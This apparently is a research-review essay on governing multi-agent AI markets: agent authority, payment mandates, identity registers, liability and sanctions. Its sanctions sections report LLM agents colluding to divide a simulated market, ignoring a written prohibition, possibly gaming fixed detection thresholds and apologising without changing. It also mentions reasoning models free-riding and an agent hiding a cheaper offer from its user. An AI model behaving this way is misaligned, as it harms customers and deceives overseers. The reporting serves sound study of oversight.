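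In Marino and colleagues' initial design, bankruptcy ends the broker's power but leaves the goods and the other tokens where they were, so a broker with instructions to sell can still sell the goods. The broker can also be left with a power or duty it cannot carry out. After a sale, it still has the power to sell goods that are gone, and if the creditor seizes the goods first, it may still have a duty to sell them. Marino and colleagues prove that in their model, changing the rules cannot alter what the agents are able to do. A new rule can remove a leftover power or duty, but only a change to the process can take away the broker's unauthorised ability to sell.

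If the buyer's firm withdraws its agent's authority at noon but the agent's access key works until midnight, the agent can spend twelve hours sending orders that look genuine. The firm has to cancel the key and any keys the agent gave to its subagents. It also has to tell its trading partners that the agent's authority has ended, because under agency law the firm can still be bound by the agent's orders if those partners reasonably believe the agent has authority.

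### What the other side is entitled to believe

An agent has actual authority to do what its principal has expressly or implicitly permitted. It has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. In both cases, the agent's actions generally bind the principal.

Suppose the buyer's firm lists its agent on the marketplace as its purchasing agent and privately limits it to €5,000 per order. The agent places an order for €8,000. It has no actual authority to do this, but a seller who has seen only the listing can probably hold the firm to the contract. If the listing had included the limit, the seller could not reasonably have believed that the agent could spend €8,000. The agent can't create apparent authority by itself. If it had written "my limit is €10,000" and the firm had done nothing to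 support that, the seller would have had no good reason to believe it. This matters for language-model agents because they can confidently claim authority they don't have.

Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects the seller because principals would otherwise keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and nobody could safely deal with an agent. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. A firm that dismisses its agent on Monday may still be bound by an order the agent places on Tuesday with a regular supplier who doesn't know about the dismissal.

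Kolt notes that these rules apply to software only by analogy, because the American Law Institute's summary of agency law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. Desai and Riedl treat the rules as a list of problems to solve, and think software can solve some of these problems better than the law does. In an online purchase, the seller's system can refuse an order until it has confirmed who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends. A human seller would rarely phone the buyer's head office before every sale, but a computer can check a register each time. Sellers that do this have less need to rely on whether an agent appears to have authority.

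### A signed mandate, step by step

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, is one attempt to make an agent's authority checkable. It uses mandates, which are digital documents with cryptographic signatures that show who approved them and whether anyone has changed them since. In the first version, a purchase with the user present works roughly as follows:

1. The user tells a shopping agent what to buy, and the agent looks for offers.
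2. The merchant prepares a cart with the items and the price, and signs it to commit itself to those terms.
3. The user reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it. The result is a Cart Mandate.
4. A separate Payment Mandate informs the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.
5. The bank approves or refuses the payment, and the signed documents remain as evidence of what each side agreed to.

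If the user won't be there to approve the cart, they can sign an Intent Mandate in advance. The mandate describes the purchase in ordinary language, has an expiry time, and can restrict the agent to certain merchants or products. A merchant who doubts that a cart fits the description can ask the user to come back and confirm the purchase.

An Intent Mandate lets the merchant see the agent's actual authority, including limits that would otherwise be private, but its terms still need interpretation. If a buyer signs a mandate for "parts that will arrive in time for Monday's shift", the signature proves that the buyer approved those words, but not that a particular offer satisfies them. Mandates also cover only what they were designed for, so a valid mandate to pay for an order doesn't give an agent the power to cancel it.

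### Which agents a model should obey

An agent also has to decide whose instructions to follow. The same message, "release the payment now", might come from an agent that manages the buyer's team or from the seller's agent.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model to behave. Under it, Claude takes instructions from its principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and its users. Another AI agent can also be a principal. For example, when one copy of Claude directs others, it has the role of a business or user in relation to them. An agent's status depends on its role in the conversation, not on whether it is a human or a machine. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, including an agent on the other side of a negotiation, as information to consider and not as orders.

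Under the constitution, if an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and should check it before doing anything consequential. An agent can't delegate authority it never had. For example, if the tracking agent writes that a manager has agreed to cancel the €8,000 order, the purchasing agent should look for the manager's approval in the firm's records before it sends the notice.

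OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the instructions its models receive by source. In its 2025 versions, OpenAI's basic rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer and then from the user. Text from a tool, a web page or a quoted document has no authority by default, although a developer or user can explicitly give it some. So if another agent's reply reaches the model as tool output, the model should by default treat it as information rather than an instruction.

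Both approaches depend on the model correctly identifying where a message came from. An outsider who manages to write where the developer's instructions go gains the developer's authority, however the model was trained. A model may also fail to follow the rules, so a firm that must prevent mistaken payments should have the payment system itself check for approval. Each company writes rules only for its own models, so in an open system the seller's agent may run on a model whose developer has quite different rules.

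### Whether teams work better with someone in charge

Within a single firm, giving one agent authority over others is worthwhile only if it improves the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing a single agent with four types of team, on six kinds of task and with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first type, an orchestrator divided up the work and checked the results. In the second, equal peers discussed the task until they agreed. The third combined an orchestrator with some discussion between peers. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and similar total computing budgets, so each team member had less computing to use than the single agent.

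The table shows average success rates. The team without an orchestrator consisted of equal peers, except on the command-line tasks, where its agents worked separately.

| Task | One agent | Team with an orchestrator | Team without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
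| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Choosing between a team and a single agent mattered much more than choosing whether to put an agent in charge of the team. In financial analysis, teams with and without an orchestrator both nearly doubled the single agent's success rate, because one agent could study company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, both kinds of team did far worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the wall. An orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although only the last task was necessary. Messages among the agents used up computing budget that they needed for planning.

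The differences between orchestrated teams and equal peers were mostly small. Peers did better at office tasks, web research and planning, while orchestrated teams did slightly better at financial analysis and fixing software. The software test used 20 problems for each of eight models, so the gap is about two solved problems out of 160.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately, 7.8 when they worked as peers and 4.4 under an orchestrator. These figures are weaker evidence for hierarchy than they appear, because they measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers inferred from records of the agents' activity. The rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the error factor no longer had a statistically significant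 relationship with performance.

Their rule of thumb is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A statistical model based on their measurements identified the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they held back for testing, but it predicted how well an arrangement would do much less accurately. The teams had at most four agents, and the AI models they used are more than a year old. Newer models succeed alone more often, so by this rule they would probably benefit from teams on fewer of these tasks.

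Much larger teams may need more structure. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has run hundreds of agents on one software project for weeks. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a summary of its experience, the company first tried agents of equal status that locked parts of the project while working on them. Agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. Replacing the locks with a system that rejected conflicting changes made the process less fragile, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe edits, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

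Cursor then separated planning from execution. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes how planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later system in which a root planner delegated to sub-planners and workers, and thousands of agents worked in parallel to build a web browser.

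This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because Cursor also changed other things and concluded that the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. Some agents also still ran for too long, and the system needed regular fresh starts to keep agents from drifting. Size could plausibly matter, however, because four peers form only six pairs, so each can keep up with all the others. Three hundred peers form 44,850 pairs, whereas an orchestrator needs only 300 links to reach that many agents, and sub-planners can share those links. The failure to take on hard tasks also looks like a lack of authority, since no agent could assign a difficult job to another or insist that somebody finish it.

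### The risks of a single decider

A single decider also helps when a team deals with outsiders. If one of a buyer's agents cancels an order while another confirms it, the seller doesn't know which message to act on. The buyer can avoid this by giving only one agent the power to make commitments on its behalf. That agent need not direct the others' work, so a team of equals can use this arrangement too.

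But everyone who relies on a single decider also shares its mistakes. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 5% of the cancellations that it should refuse. If three agents with the same error rate decide by majority, and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong approval is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

Extra checks reduce errors only to the extent that they fail independently. Three copies of one model that read the same misleading message may all make the same mistake, in which case the error rate stays at 5% even though the firm has paid for three checks. A second check is more useful if it draws on something different, such as another model, a delivery record or a person.

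An agent can also use its power over other agents to serve the wrong party. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and pays the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. An orchestrator in this position could hide even more, because it decides which of its subagents' findings the user sees. Kolt asks whether subagents should report only to the agent that appointed them or also to the human principal, who may know far less about what is going on. Reporting directly to the principal would make an orchestrator's misconduct easier to detect, but a principal with hundreds of subagents could read few of their reports.

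A firm can keep most of the benefits of a single planner without giving it every power. The planner might assign all the work but have no access to payments, and a cancellation above €5,000 might require approval from somebody the planner doesn't control. An attacker who takes over the planner could still disrupt the work but couldn't empty the firm's account. Requiring a second approval for every small purchase would waste time, so it makes sense to require one only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

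Agents from different firms may have no common authority above them. The buyer's orchestrator can instruct the buyer's other agents, but the carrier's agent has no reason to obey it, because the orchestrator's authority comes from a different firm. A marketplace operator can partly fill this gap by keeping a register of which agents may commit which firms and by requiring firms to accept certain decisions as a condition of entry. In an open environment, power over another firm has to come from that firm's consent or from the law. If the buyer wants its agent to be able to cancel late orders, the two firms should write that power into their contract, along with a way for the seller to check that the agent still has it.

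## Identity and responsibility: who is bound by the rules and who answers for an agent

A contract clause that lets the buyer's agent cancel late orders does little good if the buyer can't find the seller afterwards. Suppose the buyer pays in advance, then cancels and asks for a refund, and the seller's agent stops answering. The next morning an agent with a different name offers the same parts at the same price. The buyer can't tell whether this is the same seller, and it still needs a person or company to claim its money from.

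Knowing which agent broke a rule is different from knowing who has to answer for the breach. A marketplace may have a complete record of an agent's fraud but be unable to trace the agent's owner. A large firm may accept responsibility for everything its agents do without knowing which of them ordered 400 tonnes of steel.

### What a name can fail to pick out

An owner can bring a banned agent back under a new name. An owner can also keep the name but replace the model or rewrite the instructions, so that a record of a thousand punctual deliveries no longer describes the agent using that name. Sharing a model creates another problem. If fifty firms run agents on the same model and one agent cheats, banning that agent's name leaves any fault in the model at work in the other firms' agents, but banning the model punishes forty-nine firms that did nothing wrong.

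In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved connecting to that network.

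The 2026 breach of Hugging Face was eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attackers may cover their tracks better, and that some agents might run without a human principal.

### What a ban costs when names are cheap

Suppose a seller's agent earns €50 a week under an established name, and there is a 2% chance each week that it will leave the market for some unrelated reason. Its expected future profit is

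50 × 0.98 / 0.02 = €2,450.

The agent could also take a buyer's €400 and send nothing. If the marketplace catches four in five such frauds and permanently bans the culprit, a fraud costs the seller 0.8 × 2,450 = €1,960 on average, nearly five times the €400 gained.

Now suppose that a new name costs €1 and that the seller loses one week's profit while it gets started again. The ban costs only €51, and the average cost of a fraud falls to about €41. More generally, let g be the gain from fraud, p the chance of a ban, B the value of trading under the old name, k the price of a new name and d the income lost during the return. Fraud pays if

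g > p × min(B, k + d).

Better detection doesn't help, since even a seller who was certain to be caught would lose only €51. The ban deters only if returning costs at least €500. The marketplace could make newcomers wait ten weeks before they sell anything, but honest newcomers would lose €500 too. A refundable deposit of €450 would deter equally well and cost an honest seller only about €22 a year at 5% interest, provided the marketplace rarely confiscates deposits by mistake.

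Another way to deter fraud is to reduce the gain. Escrow does this when a seller sends nothing, even if the buyer doesn't know who the seller is. It is less useful when the harm appears later, for example when a faulty part breaks a machine a month after delivery.

### Registers of agents

A marketplace can also make new names hard to get by tying each one to something scarce, such as a company with an address. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that the law require something like this for autonomous agents. To sue a company, a claimant looks up its registered address and delivers the papers there, without finding out which shareholder or manager was behind the decision. Agents have no equivalent of a registered address. This mattered little in mid-2025, when products such as OpenAI's Operator made users enter their own names and card details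 for each purchase, but it matters more if an agent trades for days without its user.

Under Hadfield's proposal, legislatures would create a public register and decide who is responsible for each registered agent, such as the user who deployed it or the developer of its model. Anyone trading with an agent would be legally required to check that its registration is valid. Revoking the registration would therefore stop the agent from doing business, although the software could keep running. Private registers could do part of this job, but Hadfield notes that they govern only their own members. They wouldn't cover people who haven't joined, such as a pedestrian hit by an agent's delivery vehicle.

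Werbach (2026) relies more on incentives in *Agents, Inc*, which proposes three tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds a defined legal status and legal protections, including a limit on the owner's liability, to encourage owners to register. The full tier also requires the owner to post a surety bond (a guarantee that pays valid claims up to a fixed amount) and adopt a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. Courts could remove the limit on liability if owners abused it. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and the insurance market to keep the system going without a government mandate.

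The bond works like the deposit in the calculation, but it covers victims' losses only up to its value. If fifty buyers each lose €1,000 to an agent with a €10,000 bond, each recovers €200. Owners who plan to cheat can also avoid the higher tiers. Buyers can protect themselves by refusing to place large orders with agents that have no bond, but the pedestrian has no such choice.

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared database that no single party controls). It specifies separate registers for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work, to let agents from different organisations deal with each other without prior trust (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025). Singh (2026) reports that the standard is running on Ethereum's main network. More than 24,000 agents were registered there in the first week, according to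 *ERC-8004*, a page from RNWY, a company that sells a related identity product.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each agent's entry is a token that anyone can look up and its owner can transfer. This gives a banned seller another way back, at no more than the price of buying a respected name from an owner who is leaving. Buyers can see when a token has moved to a new account, since the blockchain records transfers, but they can't see a private sale of the secret key that controls the account. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer also objected that the language model isn't part of an agent's signature, so an owner could switch to a different model without changing the agent's registered identity.

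### Thick identity and the A-corp

These registers mostly provide what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, which links an agent's actions to a human principal. They argue that the law will also need thick identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. They compare an agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. Holding only the employer liable would be perverse, because the employer seldom knows what the employee is planning, and the employee can choose not to do it.

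It is hard to say where one AI agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues avoid the question by proposing a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. Humans would own it and disclose their ownership, but AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a secret cryptographic key, which the manager could use to issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. Trading partners would check each permission against a public register. Anything an AI system did with valid credentials would legally count as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming a disobedient subagent.

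Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to follow from the AI systems' own incentives. Whatever goal a manager pursues, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. If the manager gives broad permissions to a system with different goals, that system may spend the assets on something else or break the law and lose them in court. They therefore expect competent managers to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and badly managed A-corps to run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would respond to fines as a single agent, even if nobody outside knew how many AI systems it contained.

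This argument is theoretical and depends on AI systems protecting assets to serve long-term goals. An agent may have little reason to avoid a judgment that would come after its task ends. Arbel and colleagues also acknowledge that a human owner could withdraw the assets if they dislike how the AI systems use them.

A-corps don't solve the problem of re-entry if new ones are cheap to create. Arbel and colleagues reply that each one would need registration and capital, and that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a fraudster, unlike AT&T, benefits from abandoning an established name. Their own article mentions people who hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries.

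They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since some businesses prefer partners who ask no questions and others find it cheaper not to check. They would eventually require A-corp registration for AI systems that act in public, and they suggest making businesses that fail to check share the liability.

The table compares what each proposal would require. The gaps in the last column follow from what each register records.

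| Proposal | Who must act | Main costs | What it can't detect by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield's register | Legislatures, whoever registers the agent, and trading partners who check | A public register and regular checks | Deals in which neither side checks, or a new model behind a valid entry |
| Werbach's tiers | Owners who volunteer, and lawmakers who grant the protections | A bond at the full tier | Agents whose owners stay out |
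| De Rossi and colleagues' ERC-8004 | Owners who register, and partners who choose to look | Network fees | The legal owner, other names under the same control, or a change of model |
| The A-corp of Arbel and colleagues | Legislatures, human owners, and businesses that verify credentials | Registration, capital and an estimated 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per check | Whether a thief is using a valid key |

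### Pseudonyms and repeated checks

Hadfield and colleagues report proposals from an August 2026 workshop on infrastructure for multi-agent systems, attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. One proposed design makes agents traceable without revealing their owners in every deal. A third-party registry ties each agent to a responsible person or company and issues it a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by but lets the registry find the owner after an incident. A separate profile can list the agent's model, test results, principal and what it has authority to do.

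Trading partners would decide how much to check. A buyer might ignore identity when spending €5, confirm that the agent has an identifier when spending €500, and ask for the principal's name before spending €50,000. Hadfield and colleagues say that this could start with existing and proposed standards, without new legislation. They also want identity systems to keep track of copies, merged agents and separate versions, and to work both for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for those that exist for 20 years.

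The workshop's identifiers are "pairwise", which in identity systems usually means that each partner sees a different identifier for the same owner. This prevents partners from combining their records to track an owner, but it also prevents two buyers from learning that the same seller cheated them both. The registry would then have to link their complaints before they could boycott the seller together, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

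The 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for AI safety and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend credentials that have a limited scope, expire, and can't be transferred between agents. Under their proposal, model developers would announce material changes, such as further training, and each announcement would trigger a new check of the agents that use the model. Firms that deploy agents would manage and renew the credentials, and cloud providers would tie them to a particular computing environment so that a thief couldn't use them elsewhere. The new checks address the problem of a model that changes while keeping the same name, but they rely on developers to announce the change.

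Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. However, an unsigned request might come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. Bengio and colleagues also note that some popular agent systems ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may access.

### What mandatory identity costs

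Hadfield and colleagues compare an agent's ID to a passport, which can link to records of its holder's travel. A register of a purchasing agent's dealings might show competitors which parts a firm is short of, and a register of a personal agent's dealings might reveal which clinic its owner contacted. People who don't use agents could also face more checks to prove they are human. The workshop proposes collecting little data, storing sensitive records with a neutral third party, and releasing them only through due process after an agent causes harm.

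Arbel and colleagues make a similar comparison with card payments, in which the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is. But they want A-corp ownership recorded, and they describe A-corps as publicly tying AI actions to known humans. If the ownership records were open to everyone, a trading partner could look up the owner.

Identity requirements can also exclude honest traders. A €450 deposit is trivial for a car maker but might deter a carpenter who wants an agent to sell ten chairs a year. Someone without recognised papers may be unable to register an agent. Whoever runs a compulsory register can shut a trader out of the whole market by revoking their registration, so traders need a way to challenge that decision.

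Strict requirements may push some agents out of regulated markets. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents without access to ordinary payment systems could turn to cryptocurrencies, where oversight is weaker. They favour requirements that get stricter as the stakes rise, much as people need ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

### Where responsibility should end

The simplest rule is that a person or company answers for every agent. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law on injuries, property and companies may provide enough accountability without giving agents rights, and that if agents had separate legal status, owners could use it to evade liability. Arbel and colleagues object that making owners liable deters little when they are bankrupt, abroad or unable to foresee what the agent will do.

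An owner who can't predict each decision can still choose a more reliable agent, limit its budget and buy insurance. Desai and Riedl argue that software can help too. A server can refuse a request that an agent has no permission to make, whereas an employer can't stop an employee from planning a crime.

The A-corp proposal would often limit responsibility to the A-corp's own assets. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering a bill of this kind from President Javier Milei, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026. The main danger is that owners would put too little money into their A-corps. Suppose an A-corp has €10,000 and a 5% chance of causing €100,000 of damage, and a €2,000 safety check would remove the risk. The check would prevent €5,000 of expected damage, but it would reduce the A-corp's own expected loss by only €500, because the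 A-corp can't lose more than it has.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could make owners pay personally if they underfund an A-corp or use it to hide fraud. Owners would also remain liable for wrongs they ordered and for their own negligence. Hadfield says that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance to pay claims. If this A-corp had to carry €100,000 of insurance, the insurer would have good reason to insist on the safety check.

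A separate objection is that fines deter people because people fear them, and AI agents may not feel fear. Arbel and colleagues answer that fines can deter an agent that feels no fear, as long as it acts to protect the resources it needs for its goals. Whether AI agents do this reliably is an empirical question.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on the agent itself, making it a "legal actor" that has duties but need not have any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever doing so serves the principal's interests. If the law made only the principal liable, such an agent would have reason to obey it only where a violation might harm the principal, and might behave like a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit to avoid attention. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers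 to design agents that refuse illegal instructions, especially in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits.

Critics say that AI systems are tools, that they lack the intentions many laws require, and that blaming them would let their makers escape responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Courts could infer an agent's intentions from its instructions, the information it had and its written reasoning, although Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems can learn to produce misleading reasoning. Developers and users would remain responsible for ensuring that their agents follow the law, which matters to victims because an agent without assets can't compensate them.

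Kolt observes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status. Statutes in California and New York already refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

A legal system could require agents to follow the law and also make their owners pay when the agents break it. It is harder to decide whether to limit how much the owners pay. A marketplace can require every firm to accept full liability for its agents' orders as a condition of entry. On the open internet, a stranger injured by an agent has no such agreement with the agent's owner, so courts or legislatures have to decide whether the owner's liability is limited to the agent's assets.

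## Sanctions: how violations are detected and made costly

A court can order an agent's owner to pay damages, but hardly anyone would sue over one late delivery, so most penalties in an agent market will have to be smaller and quicker, such as a fine from the operator or a boycott by other traders. They change behaviour only if somebody notices the violation and the violator expects to lose at least as much as it gains.

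### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a carrier's agent saves €100 each time it puts goods on a slower lorry than it promised, and buyers catch one switch in five. A €300 fine costs the carrier only €60 per switch on average, so cheating is still profitable. The fine must be at least €500 to remove the profit, because the carrier makes five switches, on average, for each one that buyers catch, and saves €500 on them.

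Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the general condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ.

Here p is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, S is what the sanction costs the violator (including income lost during a suspension), and Δπ is the extra profit from violating. If Δπ is 100 per round and p is 0.2, S must be at least 100 / 0.2 = 500.

The probability and the gain have to cover the same period. If 0.2 is the chance of detection over five rounds of continuous cheating, the gain is 500 and the sanction has to reach 2,500. Mistakes also raise the figure. If an innocent agent receives the same penalty with probability q, then obeying the rule costs qS on average, and the condition becomes

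(p − q)S ≥ Δπ.

When q is 0.1, the sanction in the original example has to double from 500 to 1,000. If the operator punishes innocent and guilty agents equally often, no penalty deters anyone.

Larger fines can't always make up for poor detection, because an agent that has few assets or can easily take a new name may never pay them. If the most a carrier can lose is €250, the operator has to catch at least 40% of the switches. Taking a deposit avoids the problem of collection. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a study in which collusion fell when agents had to put down deposits that they forfeited if caught.

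### A market that two firms can divide

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a simulated Cournot market, where a product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. The market has two products and two firms, each run by an AI agent. Every round, each agent decides how many units of each product to make, up to 100 in total. The agents can't send each other messages, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and they keep notes on their strategy.

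Firms in such a market can earn more by dividing it between them. In the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that the experiment builds on, one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the other firm had the opposite costs. Each product's price was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the two firms made. If each firm makes whatever is most profitable given the other's output, it produces about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800.

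So Δπ is about $356 a round for each firm, while customers get fewer goods at a higher price. Neither firm has to propose the arrangement. Lin and colleagues' agents reached it by watching the market and adjusting, without being told to collude.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the ungoverned regime, the agents had no rules beyond those of the market. In the "constitutional" regime, each agent's prompt included a fixed text that prohibited collusion and market division and warned that regulators might be monitoring. In the institutional regime, a separate system detected signs of collusion and imposed penalties. Each regime had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models.

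### A public graph of penalties and ways back

The institutional regime used a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as Active and can move to Warning, then to Fined, then to Suspended. Evidence of collusion leads to a move as follows:

1. A program called the Oracle examines the firms' public output. It looks for sudden changes in the same direction, quantities that stay nearly identical for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
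2. If a pattern crosses a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. The rules in the public file determine which move the case calls for.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows this move from the firm's current standing and that any waiting period is over. It then applies the penalty and records it in a log that nobody can edit.
5. The next prompt tells each firm its own standing, the other firm's standing and how to recover.

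The Oracle uses fixed calculations, not a language model, so a firm can't change a finding by arguing against it. A warning costs nothing. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspension forces the firm's output to zero for a set period, such as five rounds.

The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of how strong these fines are. A firm that earns $1,800 from a divided market would lose $630 to the lowest fine, so the expected fine outweighs the $356 gain only if the chance of a fine is at least 57% in each round. At the highest fine rate, a 20% chance is enough.

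The graph also has routes back to Active. Warnings and suspensions expire. A firm that pays fines can earn a credit after two rounds of acceptable behaviour and use it to lower its fine by one level, as long as neither product is still too concentrated in one firm's hands. These routes matter for deterrence because a firm that will lose all its profit whatever it does has no financial reason to stop colluding.

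### What the penalties achieved

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion with a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. The index is 0.5 if two firms split a product equally and 1 if one firm makes all of it. In the competitive example above, each product has an index of about 0.54, so the index for a fully divided market is 86% higher. The researchers combined this excess with a similar measure of how far each firm specialises, and sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

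| | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Firms' average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The governance graph reduced the mean tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no reliable effect. With it, two Grok-4 Fast agents colluded less (2.40 instead of 3.20), but two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more (3.60 instead of 2.93). In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that capable agents may treat instructions as non-binding when they conflict with the agents' goals. The wording may also have contributed, because the prohibition instructed each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, and dividing the market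 achieves this.

The penalties worked more by correcting firms than by deterring them. The threat alone did not prevent all violations, since the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one enforcement action. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused 244 other requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour hadn't lasted long enough.

The study judged firms by what they produced. Language models should be judged the same way because, as Anagnou and Salge warn, they may respond to a sanction by apologizing and promising to improve, then carry on as before.

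### What the experiment cannot separate

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices in the institutional regime also included an instruction to "diversify across commodities", a report on the firm's progress and the number of good rounds it still needed. The written prohibition never changed and gave no such feedback. Some firms may have diversified because they were repeatedly prompted to. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would help settle this.

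The measure of success also overlaps with what the Oracle checks, because concentration and specialisation trigger penalties and also determine the collusion tier. A firm could avoid both by making some of each product while still keeping total output low and prices high. The fall in profits suggests a real change in behaviour, but fines also reduce profits. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. Prices and total output would be better measures of whether customers benefited.

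*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which firms set prices instead of quantities and a language model acting as a "Warden" imposed fines. The fines had only a minor effect on collusion, and with some prompts they didn't help. They usually amounted to a few percent of total profit, so the firms may have gained more from high prices than they lost in fines. The market and the detector also differed from those in the earlier experiment, and these differences could also explain the result.

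Neither result is much evidence about how to break up a well-established cartel. In the Cournot runs with penalties, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average, while the firms were still working out their strategies. *Sticky Collusion* makes the same point about earlier interventions in general, and starts its own tests from saved histories in which agents already collude.

### Who pays for punishing

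The open internet has no operator to run an Oracle, so traders have to punish each other. A buyer that boycotts a dishonest carrier may have to pay more for another one, while all the other buyers benefit from the carrier's better behaviour whether or not they joined the boycott. Each buyer would therefore prefer that somebody else did the punishing. Economists call this a second-order dilemma because it arises from the attempt to solve the original problem of cheating.

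Researchers study the dilemma with public goods games. In the version in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players decide how many tokens to put in a shared pot, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player. Contributing one token therefore costs the giver 0.6 but produces 1.6 for the group. After seeing the contributions, players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar game in which a player can spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another player, and chooses each round whether to join a group that allows this.

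Language models don't handle the option to punish consistently. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that, in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, traditional models contributed 69% to 94% of what they could, while OpenAI's reasoning models contributed 27% to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way to free-riding. In the four-player game, the option to punish slightly reduced contributions, and players who gave more received more punishment. That last result is uncertain because a program had to turn each agent's free-text decision into a number.

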